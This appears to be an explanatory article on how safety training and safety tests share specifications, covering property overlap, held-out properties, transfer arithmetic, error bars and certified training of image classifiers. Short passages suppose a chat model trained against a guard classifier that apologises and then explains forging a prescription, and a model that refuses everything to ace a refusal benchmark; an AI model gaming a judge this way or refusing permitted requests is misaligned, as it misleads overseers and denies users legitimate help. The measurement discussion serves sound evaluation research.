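# Overlap Between Training-Time Safety Specifications and Evaluation Specifications

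## What does it mean for training and testing to share a safety specification?

Safety training changes a machine learning system to make it behave in a required way. For example, an image classifier learns to keep its answer when someone tampers slightly with a photograph, and a chat model learns to decline when a user wants help with a crime. Developers then test the system, very often on the same requirement they trained it to meet. If the test covers only that requirement, the score can't show whether the system has become safer in general or has learned little else.

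The practice is common. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 well-cited papers that measure something beyond ordinary accuracy, such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve what they measured, and in 35 they did so directly, for instance by putting the measured quantity into the training objective or training on examples built the same way as the test.

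### Specifications and properties

A *specification* is a statement of what a system must or must not do on a given set of inputs. A *property* is one requirement in a specification.

For the image classifier, a property can have an exact form. Researchers in neural network verification, who try to prove facts about a network's outputs, write it as a condition on the input paired with a condition on the output. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the standard version. Let x₀ be a photograph, x an altered copy, N(x) the list of scores that the network assigns to the possible labels, and i₀ the label with the highest score on x₀. The input condition is

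‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no pixel value differs by more than ε. The output condition is

N(x)ᵢ₀ − N(x)ᵢ > 0 for every other label i

so the original label still wins. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite 8/255 as a typical bound: image files usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and each pixel may move by up to eight steps. The property holds at x₀ only if every x within the bound keeps the label. Nobody can try them all, so a program called a verifier attempts a proof. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the property holds. Correctness is a separate demand, since a network can cling to a wrong label with perfect stability.

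*Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (2022) treats specifications as expressions of what users intend a program to do. For the chat model, these are mostly sentences rather than a formula. "The model declines requests for help with burglary" is a property, and a policy with dozens of such sentences is a specification. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that the input has no natural bound. A change to a photograph must be small, because a large one could turn a cat into a dog, but a harmful answer is unacceptable however the user words the request.

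A *refusal benchmark* is a set of harmful requests used to score a language model by how often it declines. Scoring each reply requires a *judge*, which is the model, classifier or rule that decides whether an output satisfies a property, in this case whether the model complied with the request. The judge may be a *guard classifier*, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers also use guard classifiers as filters in finished products.

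The *training-time specification* is the set of properties that the training loss, data or reward pushes the system to satisfy. The *evaluation specification* is the set of properties that the test checks. Either can differ from what the developer wrote down. Early research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, often judged replies by searching for fixed strings. If the test checks only for "I'm sorry", the evaluation specification is that replies contain "I'm sorry", whatever the benchmark's title.

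The training and evaluation specifications often come from the same source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's written rules for its models as a shared framework for training and evaluation, among other uses. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, built a test from those rules, with 596 prompts for 225 clauses. The connection is closer in certified training of image classifiers, because the training loss contains a bound on the property that the verifier later tries to prove.

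### Degrees of overlap

Suppose a developer trains the chat model on requests for help with burglary, each paired with a refusal. The table below lists invented test requests, ordered roughly from the closest overlap with that training to the loosest.

| What training and test share | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| The item | "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" | The identical sentence |
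| A paraphrase | "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" | "What's the best way to get inside the house next door without the owner knowing?" |
| A template or source | "Write a beginner's guide to burgling a flat" | "Write a beginner's guide to burgling a shop" |
| The property | Burglary requests from one team of writers | A burglary request by an unconnected writer, buried in a long story about unpaid rent |
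| The class of properties | Burglary requests | Shoplifting requests, which concern another crime against property |
| The judge | A guard classifier rewards the replies that it labels safe | The same classifier scores replies about forged prescriptions |

*Instance overlap* means that a test item, or a close paraphrase of it, appears in the training data. *Property overlap* means that training and test use different items but check the same property. Items that share a template are usually the closest form of property overlap, and people will disagree about whether some of them count as paraphrases.

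*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) helps explain the row on classes. It studies behavioural test suites, which are collections of small cases that each test one ability of a language system. Luz de Araujo and Roth group the cases into "functionalities", which correspond to properties, and group the functionalities into classes. One suite for sentiment analysis checks that the predicted sentiment of a sentence stays the same when "Mary" is changed to "Maria". It has no such check for the names of organisations, though that property is closely related and just as reasonable to test.

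A shared judge is better treated separately from the other degrees of overlap, because it can accompany any of them or none. Suppose the guard classifier labels any reply that opens with an apology as safe. Training against it may produce a model that apologises and then explains how to forge the prescription. If the same classifier judges the test, it will pass that reply even though the topic did not appear in training. Rando and colleagues describe the same problem in defences, where an output filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail on the prompts that the judge gets wrong. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) guarded against this by using two evaluator models and scoring each trained system with the one not used in its training.

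A disjoint test set has no item in common with the training set. A program can easily ensure this by comparing strings and deleting matches, but doing so does not change any other row of the table. For example, if a template yields ten requests, a random split might assign each one independently to training with probability 0.8 or to the test set with probability 0.2. For any request in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The two sets are disjoint, but almost every test request from the template has a close variant in training.

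This happens in practice. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists three routes by which test signal reaches a model: samples from a common source on both sides of a split, near-duplicates, and repeated queries to the same evaluator. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026), which is about code generation rather than safety, reports that 8.5% of the rows in its test split copy a training row verbatim and 74.5% are variants of one. Deleting exact copies would have left the variants in the test split.

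AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, is designed more carefully but still leaves most kinds of overlap in place. It has a practice set for developers and a confidential official set, with 12,000 prompts in each (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Secrecy keeps the official prompts out of training, but both sets are random draws from one pool, which the same three core suppliers wrote for the same 12 hazard categories and the same two types of imagined user. Tuning a model on the practice set would therefore share sources, properties and classes with the official test. MLCommons does withhold the details of its judge, so that nobody can install a copy as a guard classifier and get a perfect score for a system that is less than perfectly safe.

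### Complete and sampled requirements

Testing on the trained property can still be the right choice, depending on what the tester wants to know. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine that wants interns with large vocabularies. The editor cannot test every word an applicant might know, so the test has 40. If someone teaches applicants those 40 words just before the test, their scores go up but their vocabularies barely change, and the editor hires the wrong people. Koretz stresses that the test had no flaw, because the 40 words were a good choice until somebody taught them. But a teacher who wants to know whether her class has learned this week's word list can test exactly the words she taught, and a high score shows that the class has learned them.

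A safety requirement is *complete* when the property it specifies is everything the user needs. It is *sampled* when that property stands in for a wider set of requirements, most of which the test omits.

Suppose sensor noise is the only disturbance to a camera on a production line, and it never shifts a pixel by more than 8/255. Certified accuracy at 8/255 then measures what the buyer needs to know, and it makes sense to train for that property. The test photographs must still be new. The property covers every disturbance the camera will face, but the photographs are only a sample of those it will take, so using them in training would make the score unreliable.

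If the same classifier is used in a car, it has to read road signs through fog, with stickers on them, and from odd angles. The pixel bound covers none of these conditions. Rando and colleagues call robustness within such a bound necessary but not sufficient for robustness. If certified accuracy was 60% on the production line, it may also be 60% for the car when measured on the same images with the same proof. The production-line buyer can learn from that figure how often the guarantee holds, but for the carmaker it covers only one of the many requirements the classifier must meet.

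Suppose the chat model's policy names 50 kinds of harmful request and, before training, the model refuses 60% of requests of every kind. The developer trains it on ten kinds. Afterwards, the model refuses 95% of new requests of those ten kinds and 65% of requests of the other forty. The *transferred gain* is the improvement over the baseline on properties that were not trained, here 65 − 60 = 5 points. The *property-specific gain* is the improvement on trained properties minus the transferred gain, here (95 − 60) − 5 = 30 points.

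A customer who needs only the ten kinds can rely on the 95% refusal rate. For a customer who needs all fifty, weighted equally, the rate is (10 × 95 + 40 × 65) / 50 = 71%. A benchmark limited to the ten kinds overstates this by 24 percentage points, even with no duplicate prompts and no errors by the judge. To detect the gap, the developer needs a *held-out specification*, a property deliberately kept out of training and model selection (the choice among trained versions) so that it remains available for testing; some of the forty untrained kinds could serve as one.

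Whether a requirement is complete depends on the claim someone wants to make, not just on the test. Koretz similarly argues that validity belongs to the inferences people draw from an exam rather than to the exam itself. In safety work, the claims tend to be broad. Roth and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between requirements, such as fairness or robustness, and the specifications people write to measure them. Nobody observes robustness directly, so any specification of it is an imperfect proxy. On that view, the sampled case is the usual one, and people should argue that a requirement is complete rather than assume it.

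Law can blur the distinction between a complete requirement and a sample of it. Roth and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as assuming that every requirement has some metric that accurately measures whether it is met. A system that complies with a recognised technical standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, to meet the related legal requirements. The company's lawyers can therefore treat the standard as nearly the complete requirement, although it is still only a sample of what matters to the people the system affects.

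Scores can still inflate when a test closely matches the policy. Koretz told the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, that even well-aligned tests are small samples from large domains, and that scores inflate once teachers concentrate on the sampled part. The OpenAI test matches the policy well, with prompts for every section of the Model Spec that concerns text-only conversations. But it averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe call the collection small relative to the document's scope.

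### Contamination and distribution shift

Property overlap is easy to confuse with benchmark contamination, which Singh and Kocyigit (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, describe as the inadvertent mixing of benchmark samples into pre-training data. Contamination involves specific test items and is usually accidental. Its boundary is vague, and researchers have been widening it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, include training items that share a test item's logic but not its wording, and found that no single standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of them. Property overlap can be total even when there is no contamination in this wider sense, and developers usually create it on purpose. It most closely resembles training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025),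 in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe as using knowledge about the evaluation task during training. They do not regard this as malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models. With equal compute, newer language models beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but the lead disappeared once every model had received the same training on the task.

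Distribution shift is a change in the inputs between training and use, such as a new camera or users who write in slang. Property overlap concerns what the system must do with the inputs, and it can vary independently of distribution shift. If a classifier is tested on photographs from a new camera under the old pixel bound, the inputs have shifted but the property overlap is full. If it is tested on rotated versions of familiar photographs, the property is new but the source images are the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, offers a rule that covers both cases, which is that the test must withhold whatever factor the system is claimed to generalise across. More trials in the same kitchen, with the same objects and camera, cannot support a claim about other kitchens, and more burglary requests cannot support a claim about fraud. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution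 Generalization* (2024) cautions that a system may score higher on unfamiliar data simply because it got better at familiar data. The same caution applies to untrained properties, so the raw score on a held-out property is weak evidence until someone compares it with a suitable baseline.

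## How can the reused part of a safety gain be measured?

### The calculation

To find out how much of a safety gain transfers, a developer needs a baseline and two groups of properties: some that training targets and some that it leaves out. Let Bₜ and Bₕ be the baseline's scores on the trained and held-out properties, and let Aₜ and Aₕ be the scores after safety training. Then

gain on trained properties = Aₜ − Bₜ

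transferred gain = Aₕ − Bₕ

property-specific gain = (Aₜ − Bₜ) − (Aₕ − Bₕ)

Suppose training has a general effect g, which raises the score on every property equally, and a specific effect s, which raises it only on the trained properties. The trained properties gain g + s and the held-out ones gain g, so subtracting the held-out gain from the trained gain leaves s. If both groups have the same baseline score, the baselines cancel and s is Aₜ − Aₕ, so three scores are enough to calculate both effects. For the chat model that went from 60% to 95% on trained requests and to 65% on the others, g is 5 points and s is 30, so 5/35 of the gain, or about 14%, transferred.

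Economists use the same subtraction, called difference-in-differences, to study policies that reach some regions and not others. It gives the right answer only if g is the same for both groups, an assumption that can fail in several ways.

The held-out properties may be harder than the trained ones. If a developer trains on burglary and holds out tax fraud, a small gain on tax fraud could mean that refusal did not transfer, or that the model has more trouble recognising tax fraud. Training on each property in some runs and holding it out in others removes this problem, because the developer can then compare the gain on tax fraud when it is trained on with the gain when it is held out.

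Held-out and trained properties may also have different room to improve. A held-out property that starts at 94% can gain at most six points, however well the training transfers. Suppose it rises to 97% while the trained properties rise from 60% to 95%. Measured in points, the held-out gain is 3/35 of the trained gain, or about 9%. But the training removed half of the failures on the held-out property and 87.5% on the trained ones, so by that measure the transfer looks much better. Neither scale is always right, so it helps to choose held-out properties whose baseline scores are close to those of the trained ones.

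Finally, the baseline should differ from the trained model only in the safety data, so the original model can be a poor choice. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary instructions with no safety content and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark with 440 harmful requests. In every case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original had. When they fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same instructions, the increase was much smaller, so the new content seems to have caused most of the earlier increase.

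A developer who mixes refusals into ordinary fine-tuning data and compares the result with the original model measures the effect of the refusals combined with any damage from the ordinary data. If the damage is equal on both groups of properties, it cancels out of the property-specific gain but still makes the transferred gain look too small. Comparing with a baseline fine-tuned on the same ordinary data without the refusals avoids this problem.

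### BELUGA

Luz de Araujo and Roth turned this kind of comparison into BELUGA, a procedure for behavioural test suites. Each functionality in these suites is one property. For example, one functionality in the negation class requires that a positive statement become negative when negated. A test case for it is "The movie was not good", which the model should label as negative.

The cases come in three types, and BELUGA trains on each with a different loss:

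- A *minimum functionality test* has a right answer, like the film example, so the model learns from it as from any labelled sentence.
- An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant, such as a person's religion, and checks that the prediction stays the same. The loss is the cross-entropy between the predictions for the original and the altered sentence. It is lowest when the model gives both the same answer with full confidence, whether or not the answer is right.
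- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, putting "I used to think" in front of a statement should not make the model more confident. If confidence rises by ε, the loss is −log(1 − ε), which is zero when ε is zero and grows with the size of the violation.

The procedure then runs as follows.

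1. Split the cases of every functionality into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train a baseline on ordinary data for the task, such as labelled film reviews. Record its pass rate on each functionality, which is the share of test cases it passes.
3. Train a model with suite cases from all functionalities and record its pass rates. The test cases are new to this model, but the functionalities are not.
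4. Leave one functionality out, train again, and test on the missing one. Repeat until every functionality has had its turn.
5. Do the same with whole classes, and then with the three test types.

Each average covers the same functionalities, so differences in difficulty cannot explain a gap between them. The method requires a separate training run for every functionality and every class. The comparison is slightly biased against the held-out scores, because leaving out a class removes training data as well as a kind of property.

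BELUGA combines the average pass rate p with the accuracy a on ordinary test data:

G = 2pa / (p + a)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays near the lower of the two numbers. For example, after a final round of training on suite cases alone, one reading-comprehension model gave exactly the right answer to only 3.8% of ordinary questions, down from 84.6% for the baseline. Its G of 7.3 implies that it still passed roughly 90% of the suite. A plain average would have been about 47, which is far too high for a model that had lost nearly all its ability to answer ordinary questions.

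Invariance tests are especially easy to pass by always giving the same answer, because the answer then never changes. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a sentiment model on suite cases that left out all minimum functionality tests, and it labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, when the true share was 47%. Similarly, a chat model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark.

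### A worked example

The table shows the G that Luz de Araujo and Roth report for ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of task data and suite cases. In paraphrase identification, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Task | Baseline | All functionalities in training | Tested functionality left out | Its whole class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase identification | 74.70 | 93.98 | 77.93 | 72.63 |
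| Sentiment analysis | 72.94 | 94.15 | 90.97 | 80.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 91.35 | 66.54 | 64.40 |

For paraphrase identification, the gain over the baseline score of 74.70 is 93.98 − 74.70 = 19.28 points on functionalities included in training and 77.93 − 74.70 = 3.23 points on those left out. About 17% of the gain therefore transfers, and the remaining 16.05 points are the property-specific gain. When the whole class of functionalities is left out of training, the score falls about two points below the baseline, so nothing transfers.

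In sentiment analysis, about 85% of the gain transfers to unseen functionalities and 34% to unseen classes. In reading comprehension, the score rises by almost 24 points on trained functionalities but drops slightly below the baseline on the rest. The results for the three tasks look about equally good if only the trained functionalities are considered.

Because G mixes two quantities, these percentages are not quite the share of improvement in pass rates. Solving for the pass rate gives p = aG / (2a − G), where a is ordinary accuracy. The published table has only one ordinary accuracy per training method, so this calculation assumes the same accuracy in every leave-one-out round. On that assumption, the paraphrase pass rate rises from 63% to 96% on trained functionalities and to 68% on unseen ones, and about 13% of the gain transfers. For sentiment analysis, the shares become 82% for functionalities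 and 29% for classes. The overall pattern is the same, but G understates the improvements on the suite. The paraphrase model gained 33 points in pass rate and only 19 in G.

The high figure for sentiment analysis may partly reflect the test's format. The baseline was trained on film reviews labelled positive or negative. Many of the suite's cases are tweets about airlines, and some are labelled "neutral", which the model can predict only by assigning positive sentiment a probability between one third and two thirds. The baseline's average confidence was 0.97, so it would rarely have predicted neutral. Training on almost any group of suite cases could teach a model to use this middle range, which would help on functionalities it had never seen. A gain that transfers within one suite can therefore come partly from familiarity with that suite, and a held-out property from another source would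 be a harder test.

The same overconfidence weakened some of the directional tests. A model that is already almost certain can hardly become more confident, so it passes any test that requires only that its confidence not rise. These tests add little to the measured gain because the baseline passes them too.

A model can also score low on a left-out functionality because it learned a misleading rule from a similar one. The paraphrase suite includes the pair "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which mean the same thing. Another functionality uses nearly identical templates for relations such as lying to someone, where swapping the names changes the meaning. If training includes only one of these functionalities, the model can learn to give every such pair the same label and get the other functionality wrong. Leaving out the whole class of functionalities can give a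 better result, since the model never learns the rule. Similarly, a chat model that learns to refuse questions about getting into locked houses could also refuse a homeowner who has lost the keys.

The result also depends on the training method and the task. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of training data and technique. For sentiment analysis, 22 of them scored significantly above the baseline on unseen functionalities and 20 on unseen classes. For paraphrase identification, only seven did so on unseen classes, and for reading comprehension none did. They do not recommend training on behavioural tests with the methods they studied. The 17% figure therefore applies to one training method on one task.

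BELUGA grew out of a smaller study of hate speech detection, *Checking HATECHECK* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022), which used a suite of 3,728 cases with 29 functionalities in 11 classes. The study held out functionalities, classes, and each of the seven social groups that the cases mention. Training on the suite improved accuracy on held-out functionalities and groups but not on held-out classes, and performance on ordinary hate speech data fell. Transfer was unsurprisingly best between groups, because the same templates produced their cases with a different group's name inserted, which makes a held-out group much closer to a paraphrase than to a new property.

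Half of the held-out cases in that study went into the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the training settings, so the cases were not fully held out. BELUGA's validation set also contains cases from every functionality. BELUGA chose from only 18 combinations of settings for each model, so the effect is probably small, but it would tend to make transfer look better than it was.

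All of these experiments used BERT, a small language model from 2018, so the percentages illustrate the calculation but don't predict results for current chat models. Model size and the way the model receives the specification can both change the result. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) repeated the held-out analysis without any training, by writing the requirements into the prompt. The instructions lowered average performance in models with fewer than about three billion parameters and raised it in larger ones. Overfitting to the listed requirements was much less of a concern than with fine-tuning, and the larger models sometimes improved on requirements that the prompt did not mention.

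### Uncertainty

The transferred gain is often a small difference between two noisy scores. A test with 1,000 prompts may be less precise than it looks if it covers only ten properties, because the prompts are not independent evidence. A model that refuses one request for a fake prescription will probably refuse the next one too.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a test into an equivalent number of independent prompts:

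effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of prompts, m is the number per property, and ρ is the correlation between results on two prompts for the same property. With ten properties, 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 1,000 / 20.8, or about 48. The table gives other designs with the same correlation.

| Properties | Prompts per property | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
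|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 49 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 44 | 10 | 440 | 157 |

Doubling the prompts for each property barely raises the effective number, while spreading the original 1,000 prompts over twice as many properties nearly doubles it. The last row has the layout of SORRY-Bench, with 44 categories of ten prompts each. At this correlation, its effective number is over three times that of the first row, even though it has fewer than half as many prompts.

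If a model passes 70% of the 1,000 prompts in the first row, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Using the 48 effective prompts instead raises it to 6.6 points, so the 95% interval extends about 13 points either side of 70%.

The correlation varies from one test to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a *clustered standard error* that estimates it from the results:

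SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of this kind. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

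Whether to group prompts by property depends on what the tester wants to claim. If a customer needs a model to refuse exactly ten kinds of request and the test covers all ten, sampling error comes only from the choice of prompts within each kind. If the ten represent a wider policy, another ten might have given a quite different result, and the error bars should allow for that. Held-out properties nearly always represent a wider policy.

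Testing both models on the same prompts can make the estimated difference between their scores more precise. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so subtracting the scores removes this shared variation. If both scores have a standard error of 6.6 points and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 6.6 points, compared with 9.3 if the analyst treats the scores as unrelated.

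When there are only a few properties, the simplest method is to calculate one transferred gain per property and analyze those values. Suppose ten held-out properties improve by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12. A 95% interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for small samples, runs from about −4 to 14 points, so the real transfer could be zero. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the leave-one-out rounds share most of their training data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The same objection applies to a clustered standard error from ten properties, however many prompts there are.

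Testing on more prompts doesn't remove the randomness that training adds. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, one small Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. That nine-point difference is larger than the entire transferred gain in the chat model example. A developer who compares one baseline model with one trained model could easily mistake the effect of a seed for transfer, so both need several training runs.

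Language models also choose their words partly at random. When Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark repeatedly on one model, the scores varied, generally more after fine-tuning. Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the variation, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against turning off the randomness for the test, because this can change the model's behaviour. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average with the randomness on, which is how people normally use them.

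Many published evaluations still leave out error bars altogether, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for calculating clustered and paired intervals.

### Specification overfitting

Papers also often lack the scores that the calculation needs. The survey by Roth and colleagues introduced the term *specification overfitting* for cases where optimising a specified metric improves that metric but makes the system worse at its main task or on other specified metrics. A large property-specific gain is not enough to meet this definition. If a chat model improves by 35 points on ten kinds of request and stays the same on the other forty, all of its gain is property-specific, but it has not overfitted in this sense because nothing has got worse. The reading-comprehension model would meet the definition if its small loss on unseen functionalities is real.

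Roth and colleagues sorted their 74 papers by whether the evaluation could reveal such a loss.

| Type of evaluation | What it reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| No overfitting analysis | No more than one specification metric and one score for the main task | 26 |
| Cross-specification analysis | At least two specification metrics | 42 |
| Task performance analysis | The main task in more depth, for example by subgroup or on extra test sets | 4 |
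| Comprehensive analysis | Both of the above | 2 |

Of the 62 papers that tried to improve a metric, 16 had no overfitting analysis, and six did not report how well the system did its main task.

The 42 papers in the second row qualified by reporting two metrics, even if the model was trained for both, so they did not necessarily measure transfer. For example, a paper on an image classifier trained against two kinds of attack and tested on the same two would count, although that test has no held-out property. Probably fewer papers would support the full calculation, but the survey did not count them.

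Advice on using these metrics was even rarer. Fifty-nine of the papers made no recommendation about the metric's role in developing a system, and only one gave concrete instructions. The survey covered the most cited papers in each field for each year from 2018 to mid-2023, so it describes influential research that predates most current work on chat models.

### Equal training before comparison

Holding out a property requires control over the training, or at least knowledge of it, and someone comparing chat models from several companies usually has neither. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them, which removed newer models' lead on the MMLU knowledge test. Models that had already been prepared for the test should gain little from this training, and the others should catch up.

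They tried it on 56 models. For MMLU, the extra training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it used about 600,000 mathematics examples. Before this training, models from after November 2023 led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K at equal compute, but this lead also disappeared afterwards.

A second experiment tested whether the method could correct for a known advantage. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each older model on task data, which produced a gap between the copies and the originals much like the one between new and old models. The gap disappeared when they trained both groups further on the task.

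They also found that much of the newer models' advantage came from the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the test compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, newer models had a large lead. Results on a held-out safety property could be misleading in the same way if its prompts look like those in training.

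Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, with separate training for each benchmark. They measured how closely the benchmarks agreed on how to rank the models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

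The method requires permission to fine-tune every model, enough computing power to do so, and suitable training data, which may not exist or may belong to one of the companies. Zhang and colleagues left out benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 training examples and models with more than 14 billion parameters. Both studies tested knowledge and skills, so it is unclear whether equal training would work as well for refusals.

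Zhang and colleagues say that giving every model the same training before a test measures the models' potential, and that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. A company about to release a chat model needs to know how often that model refuses, and extra training would change the model. Equal training also doesn't separate the reused part of a safety gain from the rest, because every model has now trained on the property in the test. If two chat models both refuse 95% of burglary requests after the same burglary training, the comparison between them is fair, but the company would still have to test them on fraud to learn how either one handles it.

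## How does certified training build in the property it is tested on?

In certified training, the training loss contains a bound on the same property that a verifier later tries to prove, so the overlap can be written as a formula. The proofs are valid even though this resembles an extreme case of teaching to the test. The weaknesses in the published scores have other causes, mainly uneven tuning and the use of test images to choose settings.

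### Verification

A verification problem has an input region and an output condition. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, give a general form for the condition:

c · f(x) + d ≤ 0 for every input x in the region

Here f(x) is the list of scores that the network assigns to the possible labels, and the numbers in c and d define the requirement. To require that "dog" never scores higher than "cat", let c be 1 for dog, −1 for cat and 0 for every other label, with d = 0. The left side is then the dog score minus the cat score, which is positive whenever "dog" scores higher. Robustness needs one such condition for each wrong label.

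The pixel bound described earlier defines the region. The size of a change is its *l∞ norm*, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the limit ε on this size is the *perturbation radius*. Each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the region is a box around the original photograph.

Even a small box holds a vast number of images. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At a radius of 2/255, each value can usually be any of five whole numbers, so the box holds 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

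A verifier calculates an upper bound on the left side of the condition, which measures the worst violation, instead of checking the images in the box one by one. If the bound is zero or less, no image in the box violates the condition. The bound must be *sound*, meaning never lower than the true worst case. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, verifiers get sound bounds by replacing the set of values the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to calculate. The larger set includes every possible value, so a sound verifier cannot prove a false property, but it may also include impossible values, which can keep the verifier from proving a true one.

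### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get a sound bound is *interval bound propagation*, or IBP, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate it with a toy network:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The calculation has three steps.

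1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU turns the interval [−2, 2] into [0, 2].
3. Subtracting this from 2 leaves y between 0 and 2.

This proves that y is never negative. The bound also happens to be exact, since y is 0 when both inputs are 1.

A full layer works in the same way. If the inputs lie in a box with centre m and half-width r, then a layer with weights W and constants b produces values in a box with centre Wm + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. In the toy network both weights are 1, so the half-width of the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Removing the minus signs keeps the bound sound, but it also discards any cancellation between parts of the network. A slightly larger network shows the cost:

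y = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so IBP puts y between −1 and 3 and can't rule out a negative value. But the first ReLU reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once, and y is never below 1.

A *complete* verifier can settle such cases if it has enough time. The usual method, branch and bound, splits the problem by whether each ReLU is on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). When both are on, the formula becomes y = 3 − 2x₁, which is at least 1. When only one is on, y is 3 minus a number no greater than 2, so it is also at least 1. When both are off, y is 3. So y is at least 1 in every case. Two ReLUs give four cases, and each additional ReLU that could be either on or off can double the count, so the time needed can grow exponentially with network size.

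### Training on the bound

To train a classifier with IBP, let mᵢ be the lower bound on the score of the correct label minus the score of wrong label i, anywhere in the box. The photograph gets a certificate if every mᵢ is positive. The certified training loss is

L(IBP) = log(1 + the sum of e^(−mᵢ) over the wrong labels)

When there is only one wrong label, a bound of −1 gives a loss of 1.31 and a bound of 2 gives 0.13. Training lowers the loss by raising these bounds, which must be positive for the proof to succeed. Developers usually start with a radius of zero and increase it gradually, because training on the full box from the start is unstable.

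The reuse was already explicit in early work by Dvijotham and colleagues, who trained a classifier on a weighted combination of its ordinary loss and a bound on the worst violation of the property. A second network, trained alongside the first, supplied the numbers that the bound depends on. A poor choice of these numbers makes the bound looser but still valid, so the joint training could not produce a false certificate. A sound verifier has no false passes for training to exploit, unlike the guard classifier that labels every apology as safe.

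Adversarial training approaches the same property from the other side. For each training photograph, an attack searches the box for an altered image with a high loss, typically by making a series of small changes that each increase it. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The network then trains on the image that the attack found. Since the attack may miss the worst image, its loss is a lower bound:

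loss on the attack's image ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ L(IBP)

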